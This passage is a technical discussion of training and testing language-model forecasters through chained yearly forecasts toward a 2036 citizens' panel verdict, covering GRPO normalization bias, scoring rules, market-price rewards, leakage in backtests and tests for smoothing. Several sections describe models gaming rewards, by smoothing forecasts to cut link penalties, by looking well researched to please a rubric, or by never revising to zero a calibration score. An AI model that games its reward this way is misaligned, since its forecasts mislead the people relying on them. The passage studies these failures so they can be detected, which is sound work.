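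The gain can be even larger when the developer wants to know which of two practices a panel is more likely to condemn. Once the paths from the two practices meet, TD uses the same estimates for both, and the errors in those estimates cancel. Cheikhi and Russo show that the error in such a comparison depends on how soon the paths meet, which may be long before the verdict. A developer could therefore have good reason to trust a chain's ranking of several practices more than its probability for any one of them.

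### Learning before any panel has voted

By December 2029 the developer has three link scores but no verdict. If the model's forecasts keep rising because public opinion is moving faster than it expected, training on these scores can teach it to expect the movement earlier. But link scores can't reveal a mistake that every forecast shares, such as underestimating how lenient panels become after hearing witnesses. Until the panel votes, training rewards forecasts for agreeing with the later model's interpretation of new evidence, whether or not those forecasts are right.

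Shorter chains can provide some real outcomes to train on before the panel's verdict. The developer could run monthly chains on court rulings, parliamentary votes and local citizens' assemblies that finish within a year, train the last link of each chain on the result, and use the same model for the 2036 panel. That would correct errors common to short and long questions, such as overreacting to a single poll, but not a mistaken idea of how moral opinion changes over ten years.

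The developer can also make early lessons easier to undo. Milkyway, the agent that Wei and colleagues built to revisit open questions, keeps its lessons in a short set of written instructions, separate from the model's weights. The instructions cover what to track, how to check evidence and when to stay uncertain. The system accepts at most one small edit per visit, and once the question resolves it uses the outcome to keep, revise or drop what it wrote. Lessons trained into a network's weights can't be listed and deleted this way, but a developer could put the link training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be removed from the model, and keep it provisional until enough outcomes support it.

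Another way to avoid the wait is to reward good research and reasoning instead of accuracy. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's research into segments. Another language model, without access to the outcome, graded each segment on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and running record of beliefs. A segment with a fatal error, such as a fabricated fact, scored −1. Any other segment scored the average of its grades, between 0 and 1.

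Training with the PPO algorithm lowered the agent's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. On 126 Polymarket questions, it lowered the score from 0.162 to 0.147, still worse than the human benchmark of 0.134. Training with GRPO instead lowered the Polymarket score only to 0.160. These results are encouraging for a method that never used an outcome, though the Polymarket test covered less than a week and the GPT-5.5 agent had a simpler research setup.

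Chai and colleagues also prove that grading segments gives the same average training signal as the final outcome, with less noise, if the grades are calibrated to the final reward. Nobody can check that calibration for a 2036 verdict, and their own preliminary study gives some reason to doubt it. In 150 research runs on live questions, those with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, but the result could also mean that the rubric penalizes errors that have little effect on accuracy. For a ten-year forecast, a rubric used alone could reward answers for looking well researched, which was the mistake Requiem's developers made. A rubric could still be useful alongside link scores because it catches fabricated evidence immediately.

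### Several dates, one outcome

AlphaBet, the outcome-trained system that Ye and colleagues described in October 2026, gives some evidence that scoring each question on several dates helps. With the same budget of training updates at each step, a version trained on only one date per event reached a Brier score of 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the full version. The improvement from using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before a question ended and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The extra dates helped early forecasts most, which is encouraging for a chain, although "early" here means weeks before the end rather than years.

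Ye and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of finding evidence from that of interpreting it. When they gave the same reader the articles found by the trained model instead of those found by the untrained one, its Brier score improved by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into a probability. This step is hard to check with a chain that hasn't reached a verdict, because the later forecaster may misinterpret the evidence in the same way.

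AlphaBet doesn't pass credit between dates. A version in which the model carried a notebook from each date to the next did slightly worse, at 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward for each date depends only on that date's forecast, so a note that helps a later forecast gets no reward. They leave credit across dates to future work. Adding later link scores to the reward for an earlier note would be risky, because summed link scores encourage a model to smooth its forecasts. On questions that resolve quickly, the developer could instead credit a note when it brings later forecasts closer to the outcome.

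### How normalization shifts a probability

AlphaBet uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training, with one change. In ordinary GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the trainer scores each one. The trainer then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The division keeps updates similar in size across questions, which is convenient for math problems, but in forecasting it changes which answer training favors.

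Suppose the honest forecast for a question is 0.60 and the model samples two answers, 0.55 and 0.65. The higher answer's Brier score is 0.04 better than the group's average if the panel votes "wrong" and 0.06 worse if it votes "not wrong". Weighted by their probabilities, these effects cancel, because 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0. On average, training therefore doesn't move the model away from the honest forecast of 0.60.

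Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences equal to 1. The expected push towards the higher answer becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the forecast drifts upward.

Ye and colleagues derive the general result for large groups. If q(k) is the honest probability of outcome k, and σ<sub>k</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores the model's various answers would get if k happened, normalized training aims at probabilities proportional to

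q(k)/(σ<sub>k</sub> + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a yes-or-no question with answers bunched closely together, and with ε small enough to ignore, this multiplies the honest odds by the odds the model currently reports. At 0.60 the odds are 1.5, so training aims at odds of 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. As the model moves towards 0.69, the target moves further still. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

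In controlled runs with GLM-4.5-Air, normalization worsened both the Brier score and the log score but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right. The forecasts became too extreme. A developer who checked only whether the model picked the right outcome would miss the problem.

Normalization causes a different problem on a link, where the target is a later forecast. The court ruling, for example, will lead to a forecast of 0.9 with probability 0.4 or 0.2 with probability 0.6, so the honest forecast is 0.48. Without division by the group's standard deviation, a ruling against the practice pushes the forecast up strongly and the more likely opposite ruling pushes it down more weakly, so the effects balance at 0.48. With the division, each push has about the same strength, so the more frequent downward push moves the forecast close to 0.20, which is the median of next year's forecast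 instead of the mean. Normalized GRPO therefore has the same fault as absolute error, even when the developer has chosen a proper scoring rule. The remedy in both cases is to subtract the group's average without dividing, as Ye and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* all do.

### Which scoring rule to train on

Training with different proper scoring rules can produce different models, even without normalization. In their August 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same 7,076 questions with five rules, using eight answers per question and 200 training steps for each rule. The five included the spherical score, which is a standard proper rule, and two beta scores. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives more weight to errors near 50%.

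| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

The Brier-trained model was also the best at ranking events that happened above those that didn't. But it beat the log-trained model's Brier score by only 0.0005, and the main comparison included one model per scoring rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance changed from seed to seed.

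One difference persisted in the estimates of how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more information or less random noise. The Brier-trained model used more of the relevant information, and the log-trained model was less noisy. In the main comparison, the log and Beta(2,8) models also had the least bias. Low bias matters more than low noise when a model's forecasts will become targets, because the developer can average out noise by running the model several times. That slightly favors the log score for the panel chain. But all of these models were trained on outcomes, and nobody has made the same comparison with later forecasts as targets.

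### Market prices as rewards

Where a prediction market exists, Lee and colleagues recommend training the model on both the market price and the outcome, because a model trained only to match the market will have trouble surpassing it. One method rewards the model for predicting the outcome accurately and penalizes it for disagreeing with the market, with a smaller penalty when few people trade.

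Under squared error, if the market comparison gets a weight of 0.3 and the outcome a weight of 0.7, a model whose own estimate is 0.70 when the price is 0.60 does best by reporting 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.67. This shift toward the price improves the forecast if the price reflects information the model lacks, but it makes a better-informed model repeat part of the market's error if the price is wrong.

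Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier method by Halawi and colleagues that counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 points of the market price on the side of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the outcome was "yes", any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Under a rule like this, a forecast that repeats the price is at the edge of the accepted range whichever way the question resolves, so a model has little reason to disagree with the market.

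*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested market prices as the only accuracy reward. Levy gave small Qwen 2.5 models a short news summary for each of the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. He scored their forecasts with the log score, using the current price as a fractional label. The table shows the average scores before and after training. Higher is better, but even a forecast that matches the price exactly scores below zero unless the price is 0 or 100%.

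| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | not trained |

The small models learned to match market prices better than a much larger model did. Levy didn't test whether they also predicted the events better. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did, which suggests that part of their advantage depended on the summaries being short. A few summaries contained the market price, but Levy calculates that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039.

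He also tested how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. One model trained on the true number. Another trained on a simulated yes or no, so an answer of 60 became "yes" 60% of the time. A third got no reward for accuracy. After 512 problems, the first model gave the right number about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. In a separate experiment with real outcomes from Manifold and Metaculus, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

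This is weaker evidence for smooth targets, such as prices or later forecasts, than it looks. In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy says he had kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which he believes weakens his results for outcome-based training. In the mathematics experiment, the division would push an answer of 60 upwards when the model trained on simulated outcomes, but not when it trained on the true number, so the comparison was unfair to training on outcomes. The division doesn't obviously explain the constant 50%, since it normally pushes forecasts towards extremes. Levy attributes that result to noise at this small scale. Larger models trained on thousands of outcomes without the division have clearly improved.

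Levy's method scores today's forecast against today's price, so it also isn't a chain. It teaches a model to reproduce the market's current estimate. To build a link, the developer would score this December's forecast against next December's price, which reflects another year of news.

### When successors supply the targets

The developer will replace the model several times before 2036, so its successors will receive most of the training and supply most of the targets. When a year-long link closes, the developer can give the current model only the evidence archived at the link's start, ask for a forecast, and score it against the forecast made at the link's end.

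Training on a link works only if the model's training text doesn't cover the year between the two forecasts. A model whose training text ends in mid-2028, and which stays in use until early 2032, could train cleanly on the links that close in December 2029, 2030 and 2031. That text covers the news in most earlier links, and the model will be out of use before the later ones close. No single model can therefore train cleanly on the whole chain, and the vote in 2036 will correct only the models still in training then. The developer should save the questions, evidence and forecasts as well as the scores, so that later models can train on them.

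Continuing to use the original model would avoid the leak, but Lee and colleagues point out that older models forecast less well and lack recent background knowledge.

Replacing the model also changes the forecasts when there is no news. Suppose that in December 2028 the old model forecasts 0.64 and the new one forecasts 0.70 from the same archive. Six points of the year's revision then come from the change of model. Subtracting them would discard a correction if the new model is right, but training on all six would be a mistake if it is merely more inclined to forecast a verdict of "wrong". Running both models on several hundred questions that resolve soon would show which is usually closer, but not which is better at forecasting ten years ahead.

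### Why the target must stay fixed

The developer should store next year's forecast as a fixed number during the update. Otherwise, as in the A-split, the program can reduce the difference by moving the later forecast towards the earlier one, even though the later one is based on another year of evidence.

A language model uses the same weights for every date, so training it to give a higher forecast as of 2026 may also raise its forecast as of 2027. Suppose the 2026 forecast is 0.60 and its target, the 2027 forecast, is 0.70. If the developer recalculates the target after every update, and the 2027 forecast rises half as much as the 2026 forecast, the two meet only at 0.80, although the evidence in 2027 supported 0.70. If the 2027 forecast rose 80% as much, both would keep rising until they reached 1.

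GRPO treats the score as a given number, so it doesn't adjust the target directly. The target can still change during training if the developer keeps generating a new one with the updated model. Using the stored 0.70 prevents this. When a better model becomes available, the developer can run it once on the 2027 archive, store the new number and use that for the next round of training. Many reinforcement learning programs similarly take their targets from a frozen copy of the network that they replace only occasionally.

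### Training on the past instead

An obvious objection to training on the chain is that a model could train instead on the many events whose outcomes are already known. *Future-as-Label* does this by giving the model only news published before a chosen date, asking about a later event, and scoring the answer against the outcome. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determines the outcome from later news without seeing the forecast.

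Training on 5,120 such examples from July 2024 to January 2025 improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on 293 later Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error fell by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size and scored 0.211. These results give developers little reason to build a chain for questions that resolve within weeks.

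The supply of usable events shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two leaks that can spoil a replay. The documents the model reads may contain later information, or the model may have learned the outcome from its original training text. Filtering documents by date addresses only the first leak. To practice a ten-year forecast of an event in 2026, the developer would need a model whose training text stopped in 2016, which would have far less text to learn from than current models.

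Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models recall poorly, such as how two items compared, or partly on invented events with different outcomes. This would provide more training material, but a model that can't recall the answer to a question may still have learned a lot about the decade that followed. Lee and colleagues also warn that a model trained on a narrow period can learn habits specific to that period. A model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a recession, and one trained on a decade of growing tolerance may predict that tolerance will keep growing.

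Earlier verdicts are also a limited guide to one without precedent. Suppose the developer finds 30 earlier citizens' panels that voted on moral questions. If their verdicts were close to evenly split, their average would estimate the general rate of condemnation with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. It wouldn't show whether the new practice is more like the ones panels condemned or the ones they accepted. That may depend on arguments nobody has made yet, or on effects nobody will observe until the 2030s. Replay can't teach a model how people will respond to those, however many old events it uses.

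Chained training can at least respond to such evidence when it appears. If the first serious study of the practice's effects comes out in 2030 and an early panel reacts strongly to it in 2031, the developer can train the model on the new forecasts five years before the vote. Replay is still useful for teaching the general skills that a chain depends on, such as weighing a poll or avoiding overconfidence, and for testing the chain on questions that have already resolved. The developer should train on replayed outcomes first, then add the panel's links, and keep enough replayed questions in every later round that most of the training still depends on real outcomes.

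## Testing a chain before the verdict arrives

A model can have a low average link penalty and still forecast the panel badly. Most of the penalty comes from the year's news, and a model can reduce the penalty by smoothing its forecasts. The developer needs other tests before 2036, and a single chain of ten forecasts is too short for most of them. Every December, the same model should also forecast several hundred companion questions on subjects that share little news. The easiest tests need only these forecasts, so a team would run them first.

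### Predictable revisions

Let p be this year's forecast and p′ next year's. The developer fits the line

p′ − p = a + bp

across all the questions. For an honest model, a and b should both be zero apart from chance. If a model adds 2 points at every link, its forecasts fall by an average of 2 points a year at every level, so a is −0.02 and b is zero. If it hedges each forecast 5% of the way towards 50%, b is about 0.05. Its forecasts of 0.80 then rise by an average of 1.6 points over the next year, and its forecasts of 0.20 fall by as much.

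If the slope is positive, the earlier forecasts may have been too cautious or the later ones may be too extreme, and the slope alone isn't enough to tell which. Training the earlier forecasts towards the later ones helps in the first case but spreads the error in the second.

In the early years, this regression hardly detects smoothing. A smoothing model that moves from 0.60 to 0.62 after news in 2027 will rise another 2 points in 2028 without any further news. The level of the 2027 report barely predicts the second rise, but the first rise predicts it exactly. The developer should therefore also regress each revision on the one before it. The slope is 0 for an honest model and 1 for this smoothing model.

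Random noise has the opposite effect. If it makes this year's forecast too high, next year's will probably be lower, so forecasts appear to reverse even when the model has no such bias. The remedy is to run the model twice each December, using one set of forecasts to calculate the revisions and the other to predict them, so that the noise in the two sets is unrelated. Even so, detecting a slope of 0.05 takes roughly 1,000 unrelated questions.

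### Revisions by people and by language models

Professional forecasters often fail the test for smoothing. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) examined successive forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they would if they disliked large, sudden changes that made them look inconsistent. A crowd that supplies targets for a chain may therefore lag behind the news even if nobody rewards it for smoothing.

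He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the slope b itself as a measure for language models. (A martingale is a series whose expected next value equals its current value.) They tracked how a model's stated belief changed as it reasoned about a question, with GPT-4o reading each step and rating the belief from 0 to 1. They tested six models with three kinds of instruction on three kinds of question: forecasts, value-laden claims from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper.

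When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive, so the models tended to become more certain of whatever they had first leaned towards. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on value-laden ones, and the slope was higher on the latter in all 18 combinations of model and instruction. Telling a model to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

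This is a limited warning for a chain about a moral verdict. The experiment covered the steps within a single answer, while a chain compares answers given a year apart, with new evidence in between. The models are also well behind current ones. Where He and colleagues could check the answers, setups with slopes further from zero tended to forecast less accurately. They suggest using the score as a training objective, which seems risky because a model could bring its slope to zero by never revising its answer.

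### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, offer a test that shows how far forecasts should move. They measure movement by the sum of squared revisions and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the two are linked by

E[(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>T</sub> − p<sub>T−1</sub>)²] = p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) − E[p<sub>T</sub>(1 − p<sub>T</sub>)].

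On average, total movement equals the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains. This follows because, for a single revision from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero if the average of p′ is p.

A forecast that starts at 0.48 has an uncertainty of 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, so its expected movement through the panel's vote is also 0.2496. The developer can also stop earlier. In the court example, where the forecast moves from 0.48 to either 0.9 or 0.2, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.42² + 0.6 × 0.28² = 0.1176. This equals 0.2496 minus 0.132, the average uncertainty remaining after the ruling.

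Too much movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, which happens when a model overreacts to news and later partly reverses the change, or when its answers are noisy. Too little movement means that forecasts tend to drift away from 50%, so the model becomes certain through a series of small steps in the same direction.

The table shows what a developer would find in December 2028 for several kinds of forecaster. It assumes that honest forecasts in 2027 typically lie 20 points from 50%, and that a year's news typically moves them by about 15 points. The last column divides movement by the fall in uncertainty; the correct ratio is 1.

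| Forecaster | Average revision | Slope on the 2027 forecast | Slope on the previous revision | Movement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always ten points too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Adds 2 points at every link | −2 points | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hedges 5% at every link | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Smooths to reduce its total penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Honest, but one noisy run per forecast | 0 | −0.18 | −0.21 | 1.74 |
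| Never changes | 0 | 0 | no revisions | no movement |

The noisy row uses the spread of 9.4 points between runs that Murphy measured. Averaging 18 runs would bring its ratio down to 1.04.

The test cannot detect a foreseeable revision from 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero, and it is weak near that point. At 0.48, a foreseeable rise of ten points changes the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty by only 0.004, so the test can barely detect an error in the first link of a chain that starts there. It is also weak on a single chain. For a chain that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that a correct forecaster would exceed a total movement of about 1.31 less than 5% of the time. Reaching that total in ten yearly links takes a typical revision of 36 points per link. Even a chain that never moves doesn't prove an error, because the news may not have arrived.

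With many chains, the test becomes much more powerful. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 forecast histories, each with 100 updates, in the 2019 working version of the paper. When the forecaster gave each piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time, while a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time. But when the forecaster's only mistake was to start at 60% instead of 50%, the movement test detected it 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. A test of whether the average revision was zero detected that mistake 52% of the time.

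They also applied the test to 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events by 3,408 people. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so the excess was partly a personal trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 4.6% too much across 286,257 sporting events, and 1.2% too much once the smallest trades were removed.

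The findings that economic forecasters revise too little and geopolitical forecasters revise too much may be consistent. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the same holds for a chain, a crowd's monthly forecasts would probably move too much, and a forecast made just after a decisive court ruling would probably move too little. The developer should therefore calculate the ratio separately for quiet periods and for links that follow major events.

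### Whether the forecasts respond to news

A forecast that stays at 0.48 until 2035 passes both the regression on its own level and the movement test, because it has no revisions to predict and its movement of zero matches a fall in uncertainty of zero. But it is useless to anyone who wants to learn from the chain. More generally, a forecaster who ignores some of the evidence can pass both tests, because the tests check revisions only against one another.

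Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tested responsiveness directly in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025). They matched yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. A model forecast each question as of the date it was posted, then again as of the article's date with a snippet of the article. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast, because the eventual outcome doesn't show how much one article should have changed a forecast.

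They report that the models often moved in the right direction but far too little, although they also describe the overall agreement on direction as low. Some of the shortfall may come from the study's design. The crowd could react to everything published between the two dates, while the model saw one snippet. One of the two measures of confidence used a scale from 1 to 10, which can't record a rise from 60% to 65%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the models a developer would use today.

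A developer could improve on this by giving the model and a group of people the same dated archive, with one important article added for half of the model's runs and half of the people. If the article shifts the people's forecasts by 15 points but hardly changes the model's, the model is probably ignoring evidence, unless the people are overreacting, which only outcomes can show.

### Backtests on finished questions

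For outcomes before 2036, the developer can use long questions that have already resolved. Suppose 2,000 such questions each stayed open for a year. The developer cuts each into monthly links and trains three copies of one model on the same questions with the same number of updates:

- The first copy learns only from outcomes.
- The second learns from the chain, with the outcome as the target of the last link.
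- The third learns from the chain without any outcomes, which is the position the panel chain will be in until 2036.

The developer then compares all three copies with the untrained model on later questions that none of them has seen. If the third copy forecasts those outcomes no better than the untrained model, it has learned nothing useful from the links alone, however good its link scores are. If the second copy beats the first on early forecasts, the chain adds something that outcomes don't provide.

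None of the studies named above reports this experiment with people or language models. Ye and colleagues trained on outcomes, Levy trained on same-day prices, and Lee, Yang and colleagues ran only a simulation. The case for chained forecasting therefore rests on theory, work on other kinds of learning problems, and indirect evidence.

The developer should report the results for each date separately. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) did this for ten models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi. Each model forecast every market at five dates between the market's opening and closing, with and without web search. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% better than the market's just after opening and 83% worse just before closing. Four of the ten models beat the market at the first date and none did at the last. Claude was 7% worse than the market on average over all dates,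 a figure that hides both its early lead and the size of its late deficit.

A likely reason is that the early price reflects few trades and the late price reflects many. This somewhat supports using a successor model instead of a thin market for the panel's early links. But the median market lasted only 89 days. TimeSeek also gives no confidence intervals, so small differences between models at one date may be due to chance.

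### How later information gets into a backtest

A backtest can make a chain look much better than it would be in live use, because later information can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. Long chains are especially vulnerable to these leaks.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a developer in 2026 collects resolved questions and finds "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published dataset consisted of questions that had resolved early in this way. The problem becomes more common as the questions' time horizons lengthen. Developers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.

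Date limits on web searches also fail to keep out later information, because pages change without a new date and today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. Using an archive saved at the time avoids the undated changes, and searching it by simple word matching avoids most of the ranking problem.

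Training creates another leak, because a model that learns who won an election can use the result to "predict" the primaries. In a chain, even an unresolved question can leak, since its later forecasts reflect later news. A model trained to match the December 2027 forecast on one question may learn what happened in 2027 and use it to answer another question as of 2026. The test questions should therefore open after the date of the last target used in training.

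Finally, the model may have read about the outcomes in its training text. The stated cutoff date doesn't rule this out, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months or using the model's release date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that a slight leak reduces the error more than one might expect. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the squared error is multiplied by (1 − w)², so moving 30% of the way removes 51% of the error and moving halfway removes 75%. For example, if the forecast would have been 0.60 without the leak and the event happens, moving halfway raises the forecast to 0.80 and cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04.

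This kind of leak would spoil the comparison between the three copies. If the later forecasts have already moved partway to the outcome, a copy trained on them is partly learning from outcomes the developer believes are withheld. That leaked information would act as an anchor, so the chain would appear to work without one.

The usual check for this leak compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried it on five leading models using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. The check still flagged four of the five, because models legitimately know more about the period just after their training text ends. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the change over time with that of a similar model whose training text ended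 before all the questions resolved. For a chain, the developer could have such an older model supply the later forecasts and see whether the advantage of chain training remains. A smaller advantage might also be due to the older model's lower skill, so the two models should be close in ability.

A backtest covers only a year or two. It can reveal errors that grow quickly from link to link, but a clean result doesn't rule out mistakes about ten years of moral change.

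### Real panels for a random sample of questions

If every forecast shares an error, such as overestimating how readily citizens condemn things, the revisions won't reveal it. The developer can look for such an error by convening some panels now. In December 2026, the model forecasts how panels meeting in 2027 would vote on 200 moral questions. The developer then picks 20 of the questions at random and puts each to a real panel.

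The draw should come after the forecasts, so that the model can't take more care over the questions that will count. It should also be random. If the developer picked the questions that were easiest to explain to a panel, the result would be weak evidence about the other 180. The developer can tell the model in advance that each question has a 10% chance of a real verdict, which gives it a reason to be accurate on all of them.

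Twenty verdicts of "wrong" or "not wrong" give little information. The average error would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a bias of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Vote shares are much more informative. If the model's forecasts of the share typically miss by 12 points, the standard error over 20 panels is 2.7 points. Panels of 25 members would keep the cost down, and the random selection of members would still move the share by only about 10 points.

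The developer should put a few questions to two separate panels to learn how much a verdict depends on who sits on the panel. In an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, mentioned by He and colleagues, two committees independently judged the same papers, and their decisions had a correlation of 0.58. If citizens' panels agreed only that well and condemned half of the practices, even a forecaster who knew the exact probability for every question would have an average Brier score of 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.105. A model that scored 0.12 would then be close to the best achievable score, but it would have a lot of room for improvement if panels almost always agreed.

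Early panels test how well a model forecasts people's judgments today. The panel chain also depends on how those judgments will change by 2036, which a model could forecast badly even if it does well on today's. Asking new panels the same 20 questions in 2029 and 2031 would provide some evidence of how well the model forecasts change, especially if it had forecast the change in each vote share beforehand.

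### Hiding the earlier forecasts

A forecaster that reads last year's forecast may move towards it, which improves the earlier forecast's score without making either forecast better. To measure this, the developer can hide the earlier forecasts from a random half of the later forecasters and give all of them the same evidence otherwise.

Suppose the average squared gap between the earlier and later forecasts is 0.024 when the later forecaster can't see the earlier forecast and 0.015 when it can. If seeing the earlier forecast makes the later forecaster close a fraction w of the gap, the second figure is (1 − w)² times the first. Here the ratio is 0.625, so w is about 0.2.

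If the gap between the two forecasts shrinks when the later forecaster sees the earlier one, the cause may be imitation. The earlier forecast may also reflect evidence that the archive lacks, in which case the later forecaster is right to use it. Questions that resolve soon can separate the two explanations. If seeing the earlier forecast brings the later one closer to it but no closer to the outcome, the effect is mostly imitation.

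A sharper version adds ten points to the earlier forecast for one group and subtracts ten for another. The shift carries no information, so any response to it comes only from the earlier forecast's influence. If the first group's forecasts average 4 points higher than the second's, w is again 0.2. But this test gives the model false numbers, which could damage the record of honesty that leads a model to believe it will be scored as promised. The developer could reduce the harm by announcing that some numbers have been altered, though the model might then trust the numbers less than usual.

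This experiment is easy to run with language models, because the developer can run the same model on the same question under both conditions. With 20 runs per condition and a spread of 9.4 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is 3 points for one question and 0.3 points for the average over 100 questions. People can't forget a number they have seen, so a crowd has to be divided into groups. TimeSeek withheld market prices from its models to prevent anchoring, but didn't measure how much the prices would have influenced them.

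Publishing the forecasts could change the panel's vote, and hiding them from later forecasters doesn't test for this. The developer could test for it by describing the practice to 1,000 citizens, telling a random half that a model expects a panel to condemn it, and asking everyone for their own verdict. The difference between the two groups' answers would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An effect much larger than that would be a strong reason to keep the forecasts private, but a small one wouldn't rule out a larger effect after ten years of news coverage.
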